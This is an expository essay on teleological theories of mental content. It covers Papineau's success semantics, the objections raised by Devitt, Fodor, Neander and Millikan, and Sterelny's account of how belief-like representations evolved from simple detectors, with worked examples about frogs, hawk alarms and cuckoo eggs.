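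*Learning and Selection* (2008) questions whether much human learning is selection at all. Following David Hull and his colleagues, the article says that in a selection process the items must vary, they must produce something like copies, and their interactions with the environment must cause some to produce more copies than others. Waves on a beach grind down soft rocks and leave hard ones, but this only sorts the rocks. Nobody would say that a rock is hard in order to survive the waves, because rocks don't have descendants. A pigeon's learning to peck a button for food plausibly does count as selection, because the pigeon tries various movements, and pecks become more frequent while the others die out.

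But someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France usually hasn't been entertaining rival beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of Spain, for the book to eliminate. Papineau's example, from 1987, was a child whose parents respond well when he points at something blue and says "blue". The article objects that infants sort things by colour at four months, before they can say anything for their parents to reward. So the parents' approval could at most teach the child what the word means, and children learn words without it anyway.

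These objections seem to damage Papineau's account of beliefs more than his account of desires. A taste for bananas looks much more like the pigeon's pecking than like reading about Paris, and the theory starts with desires. But Papineau also says that selection has favoured the ability to form each type of belief, which is hard to accept for beliefs that come from books. It might be better to say that selection favoured a mechanism for forming beliefs, and that each belief gets its function from that mechanism. Millikan takes this view, and Papineau allows that a learned desire may have a function derived in this way.

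Devitt raised two difficulties about desires. The first is that many people want more salt and sugar than is good for them, and it seems too optimistic to suppose that selection favoured every innate desire. Papineau can reply that these desires only had to be beneficial on the whole, in the circumstances in which they evolved. The second difficulty, which seems harder to answer, concerns desires such as those to be rich and famous, or Devitt's own desire that anti-realism (roughly, the view that the world depends on our minds) will perish. Most people never become famous, so making them famous cannot be the effect for which selection favoured their desire for fame.

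Perhaps such desires get their content from the concepts that make them up. Papineau says something similar about beliefs, and he needs to, because applying (F) to whole beliefs can give them the wrong content. Snow is always white and grass is always green, so actions based on the belief that snow is white will fulfil their purpose if and only if grass is green. Yet the belief isn't about grass. Papineau therefore begins with the concept *snow* and asks what it contributes to the success of all the beliefs in which it occurs, such as the belief that there is snow on the road. If concepts get their content this way, people can combine them into beliefs that they never act on, and presumably into desires that they never satisfy. He says most of these points apply to desires too, but he doesn't work this out.

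### When a false belief is useful

Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, put a different objection to Papineau. Suppose that people facing an unavoidable fight tend to believe that they won't be hurt, and that natural selection favoured this tendency because those who have the belief don't flinch. The belief stops them flinching even when they are about to be badly hurt. So if a belief is true in whatever circumstances it is biologically supposed to occur, "I won't be hurt" can be true of someone who will be hurt.

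Papineau replies that such a belief can have two purposes. Its normal purpose, shared with all other beliefs, is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires. Its special purpose is to prevent the fighter from flinching. Only the normal purpose determines the belief's truth condition, and beliefs never have to be false to fulfil that purpose.

He illustrates this with Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. Cuthbert may join the battle if somebody persuades him that he won't be hurt. If he is then wounded, his belief has served its special purpose, because he fought, but he has not got what he wanted. He would have got that only if the belief had been true.

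Cuthbert's case also shows why selection might give a belief a special purpose. His desires are biologically bad for him, since they would make him run away from fights worth winning. A false belief can make up for a badly adjusted desire. Papineau thinks our readiness to conclude that a food is poisonous is similar, because hunger would otherwise too easily outweigh the fear of poison.

Papineau's reason for separating "special" purposes from others doesn't depend on truth, so he isn't just calling a purpose "special" whenever it gives the wrong answer. Any belief can combine with whatever desires a person happens to have, whereas only a few beliefs have the purpose of stopping people from flinching. The drawback is that we can't tell which of a belief's purposes counts just by finding out what selection favoured it for. We also need to know how beliefs and desires normally work together.

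### Several beliefs and valid reasoning

A single true belief rarely guarantees that an action will succeed. If you believe that the shop is open and that it sells ice-cream, and it is open but sells only newspapers, you won't get an ice-cream. We could say that a belief's truth condition guarantees success provided that your other beliefs are true, but then we would be using truth to define truth. Mellor suggested considering only actions that depend on one belief. Papineau objects that only beliefs of the form "doing this will bring about that" can produce an action by themselves.

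Papineau proposes to settle the truth conditions of all a person's beliefs together, like solving simultaneous equations. A rough example uses three of your beliefs, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When you want ice-cream, beliefs 1 and 2 lead you to the corner shop, and you succeed if it is open and sells ice-cream. When you want stamps, beliefs 1 and 3 lead you to the same shop, and you succeed if it is open and sells stamps. Both times you act on belief 1 and your success depends on the shop being open, which suggests that belief 1 is that the shop is open. Three beliefs allow many other solutions. A real person has thousands of beliefs, in many combinations, which would rule out more solutions, but Papineau doesn't show that only one would be left.

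Bad reasoning causes a similar problem. People in a hurry draw conclusions that don't follow, and then their actions may fail even though they started from true beliefs. So (C) should apply only to actions that people validly base on their beliefs. But an inference is valid if it cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, and this definition uses the notion of truth.

Papineau doesn't think we can define validity by rules about the shapes of symbols, like those that led from P ∨ Q and ¬P to Q. For some kinds of logic, no set of rules captures every valid inference. In any case, we accept rules of this sort because they preserve truth, so defining validity by them would still be circular.

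Papineau avoids this problem by describing what the whole decision-making system is for. The purpose of a desire is to produce a certain result. The purpose of a belief is to prompt actions that suit certain circumstances, and so to be present when those circumstances obtain. Another mechanism forms new beliefs from old ones, and its purpose is to form beliefs whose circumstances obtain whenever those of the old beliefs do. This description doesn't use the words "true" and "valid", so Papineau can use it to define them. The parts of the system depend on each other, as the heart and lungs do, but biologists don't regard that as a vicious circle.

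### Whether truth guarantees success

Devitt thinks "guarantees" is "surely way too strong", because whether we get what we want often depends on nature, the economy or other people's whims, and true beliefs may make no difference to these. Even when true beliefs would help, we need the right ones.

The 1993 chapter suggests a reply. Somebody who is unlucky in love may have many true beliefs, but presumably he has no true belief that a certain course of action will make the other person love him. If he had such a belief and acted on it, he would succeed. If he is only hoping for the best, (C) doesn't apply, because Papineau restricts it to people who fully believe that what they are doing will work.

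This deals with beliefs about how to get things, but perhaps not with the beliefs from which we infer them. A woman knows that the shop has opened every Tuesday for years and concludes that if she goes there today, a Tuesday, she will get an ice-cream. The owner is ill and the shop is shut. Her initial belief was true and her reasoning was sensible but not strictly valid, because the shop's record didn't rule out its being shut today. A lot of practical reasoning is like this. If we set aside all such cases, there may be few left in which true beliefs guarantee success, and the truth conditions of everything we believe will have to come from those.

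Lucky success is less of a problem for (C). A driver who wrongly believes she should turn left will still arrive if she mixes up left and right. (C) doesn't imply that her belief was true, because a truth condition has to guarantee success for every action based on beliefs of that type, and most drivers with that belief would get lost.

Papineau's theory also allows for beliefs that have no practical use. A person may want to know what happened in the distant past for its own sake. (C) is an account of what it is for a belief to be true, not of why anyone should want true beliefs. It requires only that if someone acted on the belief, its truth would make the action succeed. The belief that there are no agents is still awkward, because nobody could successfully act on it if it were true. Papineau would explain it by its concepts, which also occur in more useful beliefs. He leaves open whether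 the account covers moral and mathematical beliefs.

### Two other accounts of desire

One could accept Papineau's claim that success semantics needs an independent account of desire without basing that account on selection. Bertrand Russell in 1921, and Whyte seventy years later, held that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. On this view, you want water if water would end the wanting. Fred Dretske's work suggests an account based on reinforcement. When an action brings about what you want, you are more likely to repeat it the next time you have that desire, so the desire is for whatever result strengthens the behaviour in this way.

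Both proposals fit how people ordinarily think about desires, and neither requires us to know anything about the species' past. But Papineau gives two counterexamples to the extinction theory. Eating salted peanuts makes you want more of them, and people sometimes stop wanting a thing because they fail to get it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Papineau admits that a more elaborate version of the theory might handle these cases.

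Papineau argues against the reinforcement theory by pointing out that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never come to want to go there for its own sake. Knowing that the shop sells chocolate is enough to make him go there when he wants some. An animal without such beliefs could learn only by coming to like the action itself. Papineau therefore considers reinforcement a fairly primitive way of choosing actions, and it would be surprising if every human desire depended on it.

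A defender of reinforcement might say that he does become more likely to go to the shop the next time he wants chocolate, even if he never wants to go there otherwise. That sounds right, and it is closer to the theory as Papineau first describes it. But he may only have learned where to get chocolate, which is a change in his beliefs.

Papineau doesn't reject reinforcement altogether, since his own account of learned desires relies on something very similar. But his account concerns the results that established the desire for bananas, while the rival theory concerns the results that strengthen the animal's ways of getting them. Neither rival theory explains valid reasoning, either, and Papineau's explanation relies on biological purposes, so anyone who wants to avoid those can't use it.

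### The evidence for a reduction

Papineau offers his theory as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not as an account of what "belief" and "desire" mean. People talked about beliefs and desires long before Darwin, so "favoured by selection" can hardly be part of the meaning of these words. Reductions can correct everyday judgements. In his example, scientists describe a liquid as matter whose molecules hold together without any long-range order, which makes glass a liquid, although most people would have denied that it is one. He says much the same about the accidental replica, which on his theory would have no beliefs or desires, although most philosophers find this absurd.

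But a reduction can justify rejecting some everyday judgements only if it agrees with most of them, and we need evidence that this one does. For example, we need a reason to think that selection favoured the desire for ice-cream because it led to people getting ice-cream. Papineau admits that his theory is worse off than its two rivals on this point.

He finds the evidence in an argument from his second chapter. Suppose that everyone who eats nothing but reheated Brussels sprouts gets inflamed ankles and knees. Nutritionists find that one patient has a virus, another has too much uric acid, a third lacks a nutrient that protects the joints, and so on indefinitely. Papineau thinks we would refuse to believe that this was a coincidence. When physically different things all have the same effect, there ought to be an explanation. For example, water heaters contain thermostats of many different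 designs, and all turn off the heating when the water is hot enough. The explanation is that the heaters' designers chose them for doing so.

He then applies this to (E). People who want ice-cream and act on true beliefs will get some. Yet the desire probably takes a different physical form in different brains, and the beliefs may concern an open shop, a full freezer or a cone within reach. It would be a mystery why such varied causes always led to ice-cream unless selection had preserved them because they had that effect. So selection must have favoured the desire because it led people to get ice-cream. It must also have favoured the disposition to believe that ice-cream is within reach when it is, because the belief and the fact together produce the result.

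The argument depends on the desire taking different physical forms in different people. If it were the same physical state in everybody's brain, ordinary physiology could explain the common effect. Even if Papineau is right about this, it isn't clear that each desire needs its own history of selection. Devitt remarks that hair plausibly has a function, but it is very implausible that each particular hair has one. An innate mechanism that is good at producing useful desires might explain why people who want ice-cream tend to get it, even if selection never acted on that desire in particular.

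Devitt also suspects that the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. We could see that hearts regularly pump blood and make a noise before anyone asked which effect explained their survival. A single belief or desire has no such regular effects, because what it does depends on all the person's other beliefs and desires. We know that the desire for ice-cream tends to lead to ice-cream only because we have already identified it as a desire for ice-cream. Papineau doesn't hide this, since the argument is meant to show that his theory agrees with everyday psychology. But the argument doesn't help with an inner state that nobody can yet interpret. For such a state, we would have to find out which of its effects had preserved it, as with the woman in the park.

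## Which content selection fixes: frogs, hawks and new beliefs

We can't ask a frog what its inner state represents when it snaps at a fly, so a theory of content has to work from what the state does and why frogs have it. Sterelny concluded that the state represents a fly, and Millikan that it represents food. In 1990 Fodor, who had earlier defended a selection-based theory, argued that selection can't decide between such answers.

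### Flies and specks

Most of the small dark things that moved past the frog's ancestors were flies. Whenever the state helped those ancestors, it was responding to something that was both a fly and a small dark thing. Fodor thinks selection is sensitive only to the occasions on which a trait helps, not to how we describe them. If he is right, "fly" and "small dark thing" describe equally well what selection favoured the state for responding to.

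Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows that the two kinds of description can yield exactly the same total benefit. He imagines a creature that eats whatever is orange and round near it, which is usually a peach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it eats 100 such things. It gains 5 units of benefit from each of the 90 that are peaches and loses 1 unit on each of the other ten. If we call its mechanism a peach detector, it has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, and the total is 450 − 10 = 440. If we call it a detector of orange round things, the ten false alarms count as hits too, so it has 100 hits worth 4.4 units on average, and the total is again 440.

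In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación* (the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper), Papineau replied that biologists want to know why a trait helped, and not only when it did. The ten things that weren't peaches did the creature no good, so its habit persisted because of the peaches. A frog likewise gains nothing by swallowing a speck of dirt. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* argues in a note that Fodor went wrong by looking at what causes the frog's state, when biological purposes always concern results. A speck can cause the state as easily as a fly can, but the frog benefits from snapping only when it catches a fly.

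The same note calls this the "horizontal" question, whether the state represents flies or any small dark thing. That leaves the "vertical" question of why the state should represent a fly rather than food, survival or the spread of the frog's genes. Catching a fly is a way of getting food, and getting food is a way of surviving. All of these are results, so looking at results doesn't settle which one the state represents.

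### Producers and consumers

The frog's eye and the nerve cells behind it produce the state, and the system that controls the tongue uses it. Millikan calls these the producer and the consumer. In a producer-based theory, content depends on what the producer is supposed to respond to. Neander holds a view of this kind, as did Dretske, who defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand. Millikan and Papineau hold that content depends on what the consumer needs. In Papineau's example, one monkey calls and others respond, and the call's truth condition is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive.

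Neander's argument starts from an imaginary mountain antelope with a trait that alters its haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelope therefore takes up more oxygen, lives higher up, finds more food and leaves more young. Selection favoured the trait for all of these effects, which Papineau compares to the folds of a concertina. But if an antelope is short of oxygen, the cause may be its lungs. The trait is certain to be at fault only if the haemoglobin is unaltered, so altering the haemoglobin is the function specific to that trait.

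Neander applies this test to the frog's detection system and concludes that its specific function is to detect small dark things. This answer is attractive partly because a frog that snaps at a pellet seems to have nothing wrong with its eyes. Papineau accepts what she says about the antelope but not about the frog. The system's effects include the tongue shooting out, the tongue hitting something and the frog catching a fly. Detecting something isn't one of its effects, and "detect" is too close to "represent" for a theory of representation to take it for granted. Neander could say that the effect is snapping *in response to* small dark things, but it seems just as correct to say that the frog snaps in response to flies.

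Neander's more recent work, as Martínez describes it, limits the theory to the sensory representations investigated in neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of animal behaviour. For that field's purposes, "small, dark and moving" may be a better description than "fly". But it is hard to say why the theory should stop there and not go on to shadows on the retina. The frog's brain responds to small dark things only by responding to those shadows, and few people think that it represents its own retina.

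Millikan's approach deals with the retina more easily. Artiga considers dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of the visual field in a certain direction. The firing sends the dragonfly along a path that ends in a catch about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that it hunts only mosquitoes. Once the neurons have fired, the flight succeeds because there is a mosquito where the dragonfly is heading, whatever pattern of light is on its retina.

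But the mosquito also had to be nutritious and free of poison, and these facts help explain the consumer's past success too. Papineau makes a similar objection to Millikan's view that the frog's state represents food. A fly might feed the frog but also sterilize it, in which case catching the fly would bring no advantage that selection could act on. So we could just as well say that the state represents something that will increase reproduction.

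One could combine all these answers and say that the dragonfly's neurons represent a small, nutritious, unpoisoned mosquito that is good for reproduction. Artiga objects that a theory has to give plausible contents as well as determinate ones. He borrows Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday, which gives determinate but implausible contents. Bergman (2021) also separates implausible contents from indeterminate ones, and finds that the simpler versions of teleosemantics tend to produce indeterminate ones.

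### Wanting a fly

Papineau's answer to the vertical question applies to animals with desires. Suppose an animal wants to eat a fly in particular, as a person might want chocolate and not just any food. This desire and a belief together make the animal shoot out its tongue. If the purpose of beliefs is to satisfy desires, this one is the belief that a fly is within reach. A beetle might keep the animal alive just as well, but it wouldn't satisfy this desire.

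Fodor can ask the same question about the desire. When you want food, your arm moves, a spoon enters your mouth, food reaches your stomach, you digest it, and you stay alive long enough to have children. Counting only the most immediate effect, as Papineau does with the desire for sex, seems to imply that you wanted to move your arm.

To avoid this, Papineau excludes the earliest and latest results in the series. The early ones depend on your beliefs as well as the desire. If you had thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would have made you walk there. The late ones depend on other organs, so your stomach can fail to digest the food without anything being wrong with your desire. The remaining result is that food reaches your stomach, and he takes this to be what you desire.

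The test is less clear-cut than this suggests, because someone with a paralysed arm may fail to get food even though her desire is working perfectly. A lack of food in the stomach therefore doesn't show that the desire is at fault either. Papineau can reply that the arm only carries out the action that her desire and beliefs determine, but then he needs some way to decide which parts of the body to hold fixed.

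Another test in the 1993 chapter handles this case better. A desire's own purpose is the result it makes us pursue whether or not we believe that result leads to anything else. The paralysed woman would still try to get food by other means, perhaps by asking for it. If she still wanted it after learning that eating would shorten her life, she didn't want it only to survive. This test requires us to tell what a creature is pursuing, which is harder with a frog because it can't vary its methods much.

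### Frogs without desires

Papineau cites physiological research suggesting that frogs have no general system for making decisions. One channel of visual information guides snapping, another guides the frog around obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. The signal that makes the frog snap at a fly has no other use. Since it always leads to the same movement, we could read it as an instruction to snap as well as a report of what is there.

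In 1998 Papineau concluded that the frog's state has no definite content. He thought this explained why philosophers disagree so much about what it represents and why most of us have no firm opinion. Nicholas Agar had said that a theory of content should deal with simple animals first, because if it fails with frogs it can hardly succeed with people. Papineau replied that the frog's organs do have functions, but that content may require a more complicated arrangement of functions than frogs have. That seems a fair reply, because a theory of content need not begin with animals that may lack it.

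By 2003 Papineau was less sure that only desires could supply a definite goal. We can apply Neander's test to the whole system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue. If this system catches a fly and the frog fails to swallow it, the fault may be in the throat. The system's own function is therefore to catch flies, and the signal it receives represents that a fly is there.

However, this answer treats the signal as part of the prey-catching system. The signal also belongs to a larger system that gets food into the stomach, and to a still larger one that digests it. Papineau says the signal represents something to fill the stomach relative to the first of these larger systems, and a source of nutrients relative to the second. He also gave up his 1998 suggestion that a frog that stopped snapping when full would have something like a desire, and so a state with definite content.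 He now thought the frog's hunger would also have to be interpreted relative to some system.

So his answer to the vertical question works for a creature without desires only if we first say which system we mean. He considers two ways to deal with this. The first is to say that only the parts of a belief-desire system represent anything, which would probably exclude hormones and the cells that vision scientists call edge detectors. It would still include an animal whose innate behaviour depended on combinations of drives and sensory states, so that it reacted to the sight of a pond differently when thirsty than when hot.

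Or we could accept that one signal means different things to different systems. Papineau finds this reasonable, because we attribute content to keep track of when behaviour will have a certain result, and we may be interested in several results. Bergman (2024) goes further and reports having argued that indeterminacy is an acceptable feature of teleosemantics.

Papineau admits in a note that the problem also applies to people. A belief about a possible sexual partner can combine with a desire for sex, but it also contributes to a larger system that leads to conception. Relative to that system, it represents a possible co-parent. Papineau says that if we want definite contents, we have to insist that only the belief-desire system counts. This is partly justified, since he set out to explain beliefs and desires. But selection also shaped the larger system, and selection alone doesn't justify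 ignoring it.

### A useful state that is usually wrong

Natural selection can favour states that are wrong most of the time. Devitt, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, gives the example of a small bird, hunted by hawks, that often takes fright at a harmless bird or a shadow. These false alarms do it little harm, but a single unnoticed hawk may kill it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far this can go. Suppose that fleeing does the bird 1 unit of harm, through lost feeding time, and that being caught does 100. Suppose also that fleeing always saves the bird, and that a hawk always catches it if it stays put. If the chance of a hawk is *p*, the average harm is 1 from fleeing and 100 × *p* from staying, so fleeing is better whenever *p* is more than 1 in 100. If hawks cast one shadow in ten, we can compare the total harm from different ways of responding to 1,000 shadows.

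| Response | Flights | Hawks missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee from every shadow | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee only when certain, and recognize 60 hawks in 100 | 60 | 40 | 4,060 |
| Never flee | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

Birds that flee from every shadow are wrong nine times in ten, yet they do about four times as well as birds that never raise a false alarm. A bird that recognized every hawk would do better still, losing only 100, but selection can favour only mechanisms that actually arise.

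This is a problem for theories on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The bird's alarm usually has a harmless cause, so on these theories it should represent something harmless. Stampe's appeal to normal conditions doesn't help, because the bird makes these mistakes in good light and with healthy eyes. Defining "normal" as the conditions in which selection favoured the mechanism doesn't help either, since false alarms were just as common then. Devitt thinks the problem defeats any theory based on reliable causes, even one that also refers to the mechanism's function.

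He may be right about reliable causes, but there are weaker kinds of correlation. For Martínez, a state indicates hawks if it is more likely to occur when a hawk is present than it is in general, and this is no accident. Suppose the bird sees a shadow at one moment in ten, and one shadow in ten is a hawk's. A hawk is then present at one moment in a hundred, but when the alarm is on, the chance of a hawk rises to one in ten. The alarm therefore indicates hawks, although it is usually wrong. A theory that combined weak indication with selected functions could allow for an alarm that is usually wrong. But the alarm indicates shadows and harmless birds in the same sense, so the theory would have to rely almost entirely on functions to choose between them and hawks.

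Papineau looks to results instead, and the table supports his view. Each of the 100 true alarms saves the bird 99 units, because it gives up 1 to avoid losing 100. Each of the 900 false alarms loses it 1. The true alarms gain 9,900 units in total and the false ones lose 900, so the whole benefit comes from the occasions when there was a hawk. This is a good reason to say the alarm represents hawks, or at least predators.

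Devitt denies that Papineau can say this, because Papineau's 1987 book requires a type of belief to have "had a history of usually being true", and the alarm has no such history. Devitt is right about Papineau's wording, but the theory doesn't seem to need "usually". It needs the true instances to explain why the state persisted, and they can do so even if they are rare, just as the few sperm that reach an egg explain why there are sperm. By 1993 Papineau was saying that a whole community might be wrong about something most of the time. Devitt also says that selection favoured beliefs that were "true when it mattered for survival", which is close to this weaker requirement.

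False alarms raise another difficulty for Papineau's account of truth. Suppose a woman runs from a shadow because she believes it is a bear. She wants to avoid being mauled, and she isn't mauled. Her action satisfied her desire, so its success can't have depended on a bear being there. Papineau can reply that people act on the same belief in different ways, depending on what they want. If she had wanted to photograph a bear, the same belief would have made her reach for her camera, and she would have got her photograph only if the bear was real.

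The bird uses its alarm only to flee, so we can't give this reply here. We could compare fleeing with staying put, and say that the alarm represents the circumstance in which fleeing is better. That gives the right answer, but it measures success by survival, as Millikan does, rather than by satisfied desires.

### States with no history of their own

Selection has had many chances to act on the bird's alarm, but not on most human beliefs. Devitt's point about hair applies here. Perhaps the mechanism that produces beliefs has a function, although individual beliefs do not.

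On Millikan's view, each belief derives its function from that mechanism. A speedometer shows how this could work. Its designers chose a mechanism whose needle moves with the car's speed. When the needle points to 83, the car is supposed to be going 83, even if no car with that kind of speedometer has ever gone exactly that speed. That needle position gets its function from the mechanism, so it doesn't need a history of its own.

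Devitt replies that the mechanism's function leaves the explanation incomplete, because we still need a rule for which state goes with which circumstance. If the rule is that each state represents what usually causes it, the bird's false alarms refute it again. But we could find the rule by looking at how the states are used. Drivers who rely on speedometers avoid fines because the needle's position matches the car's speed, and this match is part of why people keep making speedometers. To explain beliefs in a similar way, we would look for the match between inner states and the world that has made actions succeed. In 1991 Devitt called Millikan's theory the most detailed of its kind and said that its complexity had so far discouraged a detailed critique.

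Devitt also objects that a belief can have a definite content before selection has had any chance to act on it. Suppose you are the first person to believe that the town museum sells ice-cream. If a type of belief has no content until some instances have been true and led to success, then your belief isn't yet about anything. Devitt thinks it is plainly about the museum from the start. The account also implies that some instances are true before they have content, but Devitt thinks Papineau could explain this oddity away, presumably by saying that these instances occurred in the right circumstances without yet representing them.

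Papineau's best reply is to start from the parts of the belief, as he does with the belief that snow is white, because the parts do have a history. You have often acted on beliefs about the museum, about what shops sell and about ice-cream. When you believed that the museum was open, your actions succeeded if it was, and when you believed that the corner shop sold ice-cream, they succeeded if it did. If each concept contributes in a regular way to what success requires, we can combine the contributions and work out that success with the new belief requires the museum to sell ice-cream.

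The same reply covers desires that have never been satisfied, such as most people's desire for fame. It also helps with desires whose satisfaction brings no reward. Devitt points out that a fan who wants the Redskins to win an American football game gets no reward if they win but the fan doesn't hear about it.

Devitt says that Papineau's account of concepts may work, "but it is very swift". In his book, Papineau says that the purpose of a concept is to let us form certain beliefs, then redescribes that purpose as referring to something. But successfully buying an ice-cream depends on a desire and several beliefs, each made of several concepts, and selection has to act on the whole combination. Biologists can often separate the contributions of two organs by studying animals in which only one is damaged. We would need something similar for concepts, such as a comparison between actions whose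 beliefs differ in only one concept. That may be possible, but Papineau doesn't show how.

The reply also doesn't help when a concept is itself new. In his 1987 book, Papineau applied his theory of purposes directly only to what he called observational concepts. He held that any other concept refers to whatever has a causal role in the world that mirrors the concept's role in our thinking. Devitt considers this "simply dreadful". We connect *bachelor* with *unmarried*, but bachelors don't cause unmarried things, or the other way round. Papineau also let all of a concept's connections count, so a single mistake about atoms would mean that our concept *atom* referred to nothing. But physicists have surely made mistakes about atoms and still been thinking about them.

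It seems better to say, as Devitt himself does, that concepts such as *paediatrician* get their content from other concepts. Selection would then have to explain only the most basic ones. But there was also a first time that each child used a basic concept. If learning gave the concept its function by preserving the uses that worked, then the child's earliest uses weren't about anything. To avoid that conclusion, Papineau would have to say that the concept inherited a function from an innate mechanism for forming concepts, as Millikan's theory allows.

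## Sterelny's later account: how a detector becomes a belief

The signal that makes a frog snap has no other use, but a belief can lead to many actions. Someone who believes there is a fly in the kitchen may swat it, open a window or leave it alone. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny tried to explain how beliefs could have evolved from states like the frog's. He took from Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that minds exist to cope with complicated surroundings, and asked which complications would make belief-like states worth having.

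In an earlier collection, Sterelny had said that an animal represents a thing, rather than merely detecting it, if it can track the thing in several ways. In a review of that collection, *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sneddon (2001) notes that Sterelny had come to see this dividing line as somewhat arbitrary. Sneddon agrees, but thinks the difference between fragile and robust tracking still matters. In Sterelny's 2003 book, the move to robust tracking became one of two steps towards belief.

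### One cue, one response

Sterelny starts with what he calls a detection system, which links one signal from the environment to one useful response. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, because the gust may come from a striking toad. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, points out that it isn't clear whether any real animal is quite this inflexible, but he finds the idea useful as a simplified starting point.

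Detection systems take few resources to build and run, and they work well as long as the signal reliably accompanies the thing that matters to the animal. Sterelny calls an environment *transparent* to an animal when the signals it can pick up are reliable in this way. In a *translucent* environment, the same important thing may give off different signals, and one signal may come from several things. An environment is *hostile* when other living things cause the confusion by hiding or deceiving.

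A detection system can't deal with faked signals, because it has nothing to check a signal against. Some fireflies, for example, find mates by flying towards a particular sequence of flashes, and some predators produce the same sequence to catch them. Ants attack intruders that lack the right chemical signals, so a parasitic beetle that copies the signals can get past them. If the beetle also copies the right gestures, it can get the ants to feed it.

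In *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a review of Sterelny's book, Browne compares this kind of deception to pollution. But he observes that false signals depend on true ones. An edible moth gains no protection by looking like a poisonous one unless the poisonous moth's colours signal poison. So a single cue may still carry some information in a hostile environment, and an animal can do better by combining it with others.

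### Many cues for one thing

Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, so a warbler has to tell which eggs are her own. If she accepts a cuckoo's egg she may lose her whole brood, but throwing out the wrong egg loses her a chick. According to Sterelny, warblers use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. He calls this robust tracking, which means using many cues to track one feature of the world.

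An invented example shows how much the extra cues help. Suppose there are 100 cuckoo eggs and 1,000 warbler eggs. Each cue indicates a cuckoo for 80 per cent of the cuckoo eggs and 10 per cent of the warbler eggs, and the cues go wrong independently.

| Rule for throwing out an egg | Cuckoo eggs thrown out | Warbler eggs thrown out |
|---|---|---|
| One particular cue | 80 | 100 |
| Both of two cues | 64 | 10 |
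| Any two of three cues | about 90 | 28 |

Requiring both of two cues saves most of the warblers' eggs but lets more cuckoos through. Requiring any two of three cues saves more warbler eggs and catches more cuckoo eggs than relying on one cue. It also gives some protection against deception. If cuckoos evolved eggs exactly the right size, a warbler that went by size alone would throw out only 10 of the 100 cuckoo eggs, but one that required any two of three cues would still throw out about 67. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real cues don't fail so independently. An egg that is too big may also be an odd shape.

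Sterelny predicts that selection will favour robust tracking if its benefits outweigh the drawbacks of extra senses and processing, and if suitable variations happen to arise. He doesn't claim that it will evolve wherever it would help. However well a warbler tracks cuckoo eggs, she uses the result only to decide whether to throw an egg out.

### One state, many actions

An animal has response breadth when it can respond to the same thing in more than one way. For example, when a vervet monkey recognizes a martial eagle, it may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert, depending on the circumstances.

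Sterelny says that an animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has decoupled representations. These are internal states that track something in the world but don't have the function of producing any particular behaviour. The monkey's recognition of the eagle affects what the monkey does, but doesn't determine it alone. Sterelny considers such states "belief-like". He allows that a single cue could in principle produce one, but thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because single cues aren't reliable enough for a state that guides many actions.

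Sterelny also writes that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". A blog post, *Decoupled Representation* (2005), objects that an animal could have either one without the other. One animal might have many responses, each triggered by its own stimulus, and react only to what it senses at that moment. Another might draw on long-term memory but use it only to decide between two options. The post suggests that the two will usually go together, because decoupled representations help an animal choose well when it has many options. That seems right, and it means that the number of an animal's responses is at best a rough guide to whether it has anything like beliefs.

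### Truth as "fuel for success"

Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because they give an animal stored information that it can use in many different actions. For example, a monkey that remembered where eagles nest could use that memory to decide where to feed, where to sleep and when to keep quiet.

This resembles Papineau's success semantics, since both connect truth with success in many actions. But Papineau uses success to explain what a belief is about, whereas Sterelny assumes that the monkey's state tracks eagles and uses success to explain why selection would favour such a state. Sterelny therefore needs only that animals with true beliefs generally do better, not that truth guarantees success, which Devitt thought too strong a requirement. The disadvantage is that "fuel for success" doesn't explain why the monkey's state represents an eagle and not, say, any large bird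 overhead.

Selection can favour a mechanism that makes many mistakes that do little harm, like the small bird's hawk alarm. Sterelny thought this was true only of states that drive one type of behaviour. Once a state guides many actions, there is no longer a reason to prefer false alarms to misses, or the reverse, so he predicted that selection would favour more reliable mechanisms.

A later modelling paper, *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tests both parts of this claim. It compares two mechanisms for detecting predators. Mechanism 1 gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no predator and misses 10 per cent of predators. For Mechanism 2, these rates are 10 and 5 per cent. A correct response is worth 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a miss 0.1. If a predator is present half the time, Mechanism 2 does slightly better, with an average of 0.953 against 0.943.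 Sterelny would expect this, since the extra mistakes Mechanism 2 makes are false alarms, which are less harmful than misses.

But if a predator is present only 1 per cent of the time, Mechanism 1 does better, with 0.974 against 0.950. Each mistake is as harmful as before, but predators are now so rare that Mechanism 2's extra false alarms do more harm than its extra detections prevent. Sterelny considered how harmful each mistake is but ignored how often there is an opportunity to make it, which is a form of the base-rate fallacy. He was right that selection *can* favour the mechanism with more false alarms, but wrong to suggest that this depends only on which mistakes are less harmful.

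The second part of his claim is better supported. In another version of the model, the animal's response depends on other information as well as on whether it has detected a predator. If two mechanisms differ only in how many predators they miss, selection favours the one that misses fewer. However, selection favours reliability even more strongly when a state drives a single behaviour. Suppose that an improved mechanism detects ten more predators in every hundred. If animals always flee when they detect a predator and never otherwise, ten more of them will flee. If they flee 80 per cent of the time when they detect one and 20 per cent of the time when they don't, only six more will. If detecting a predator made no difference to what they did, reliability would have no benefit.

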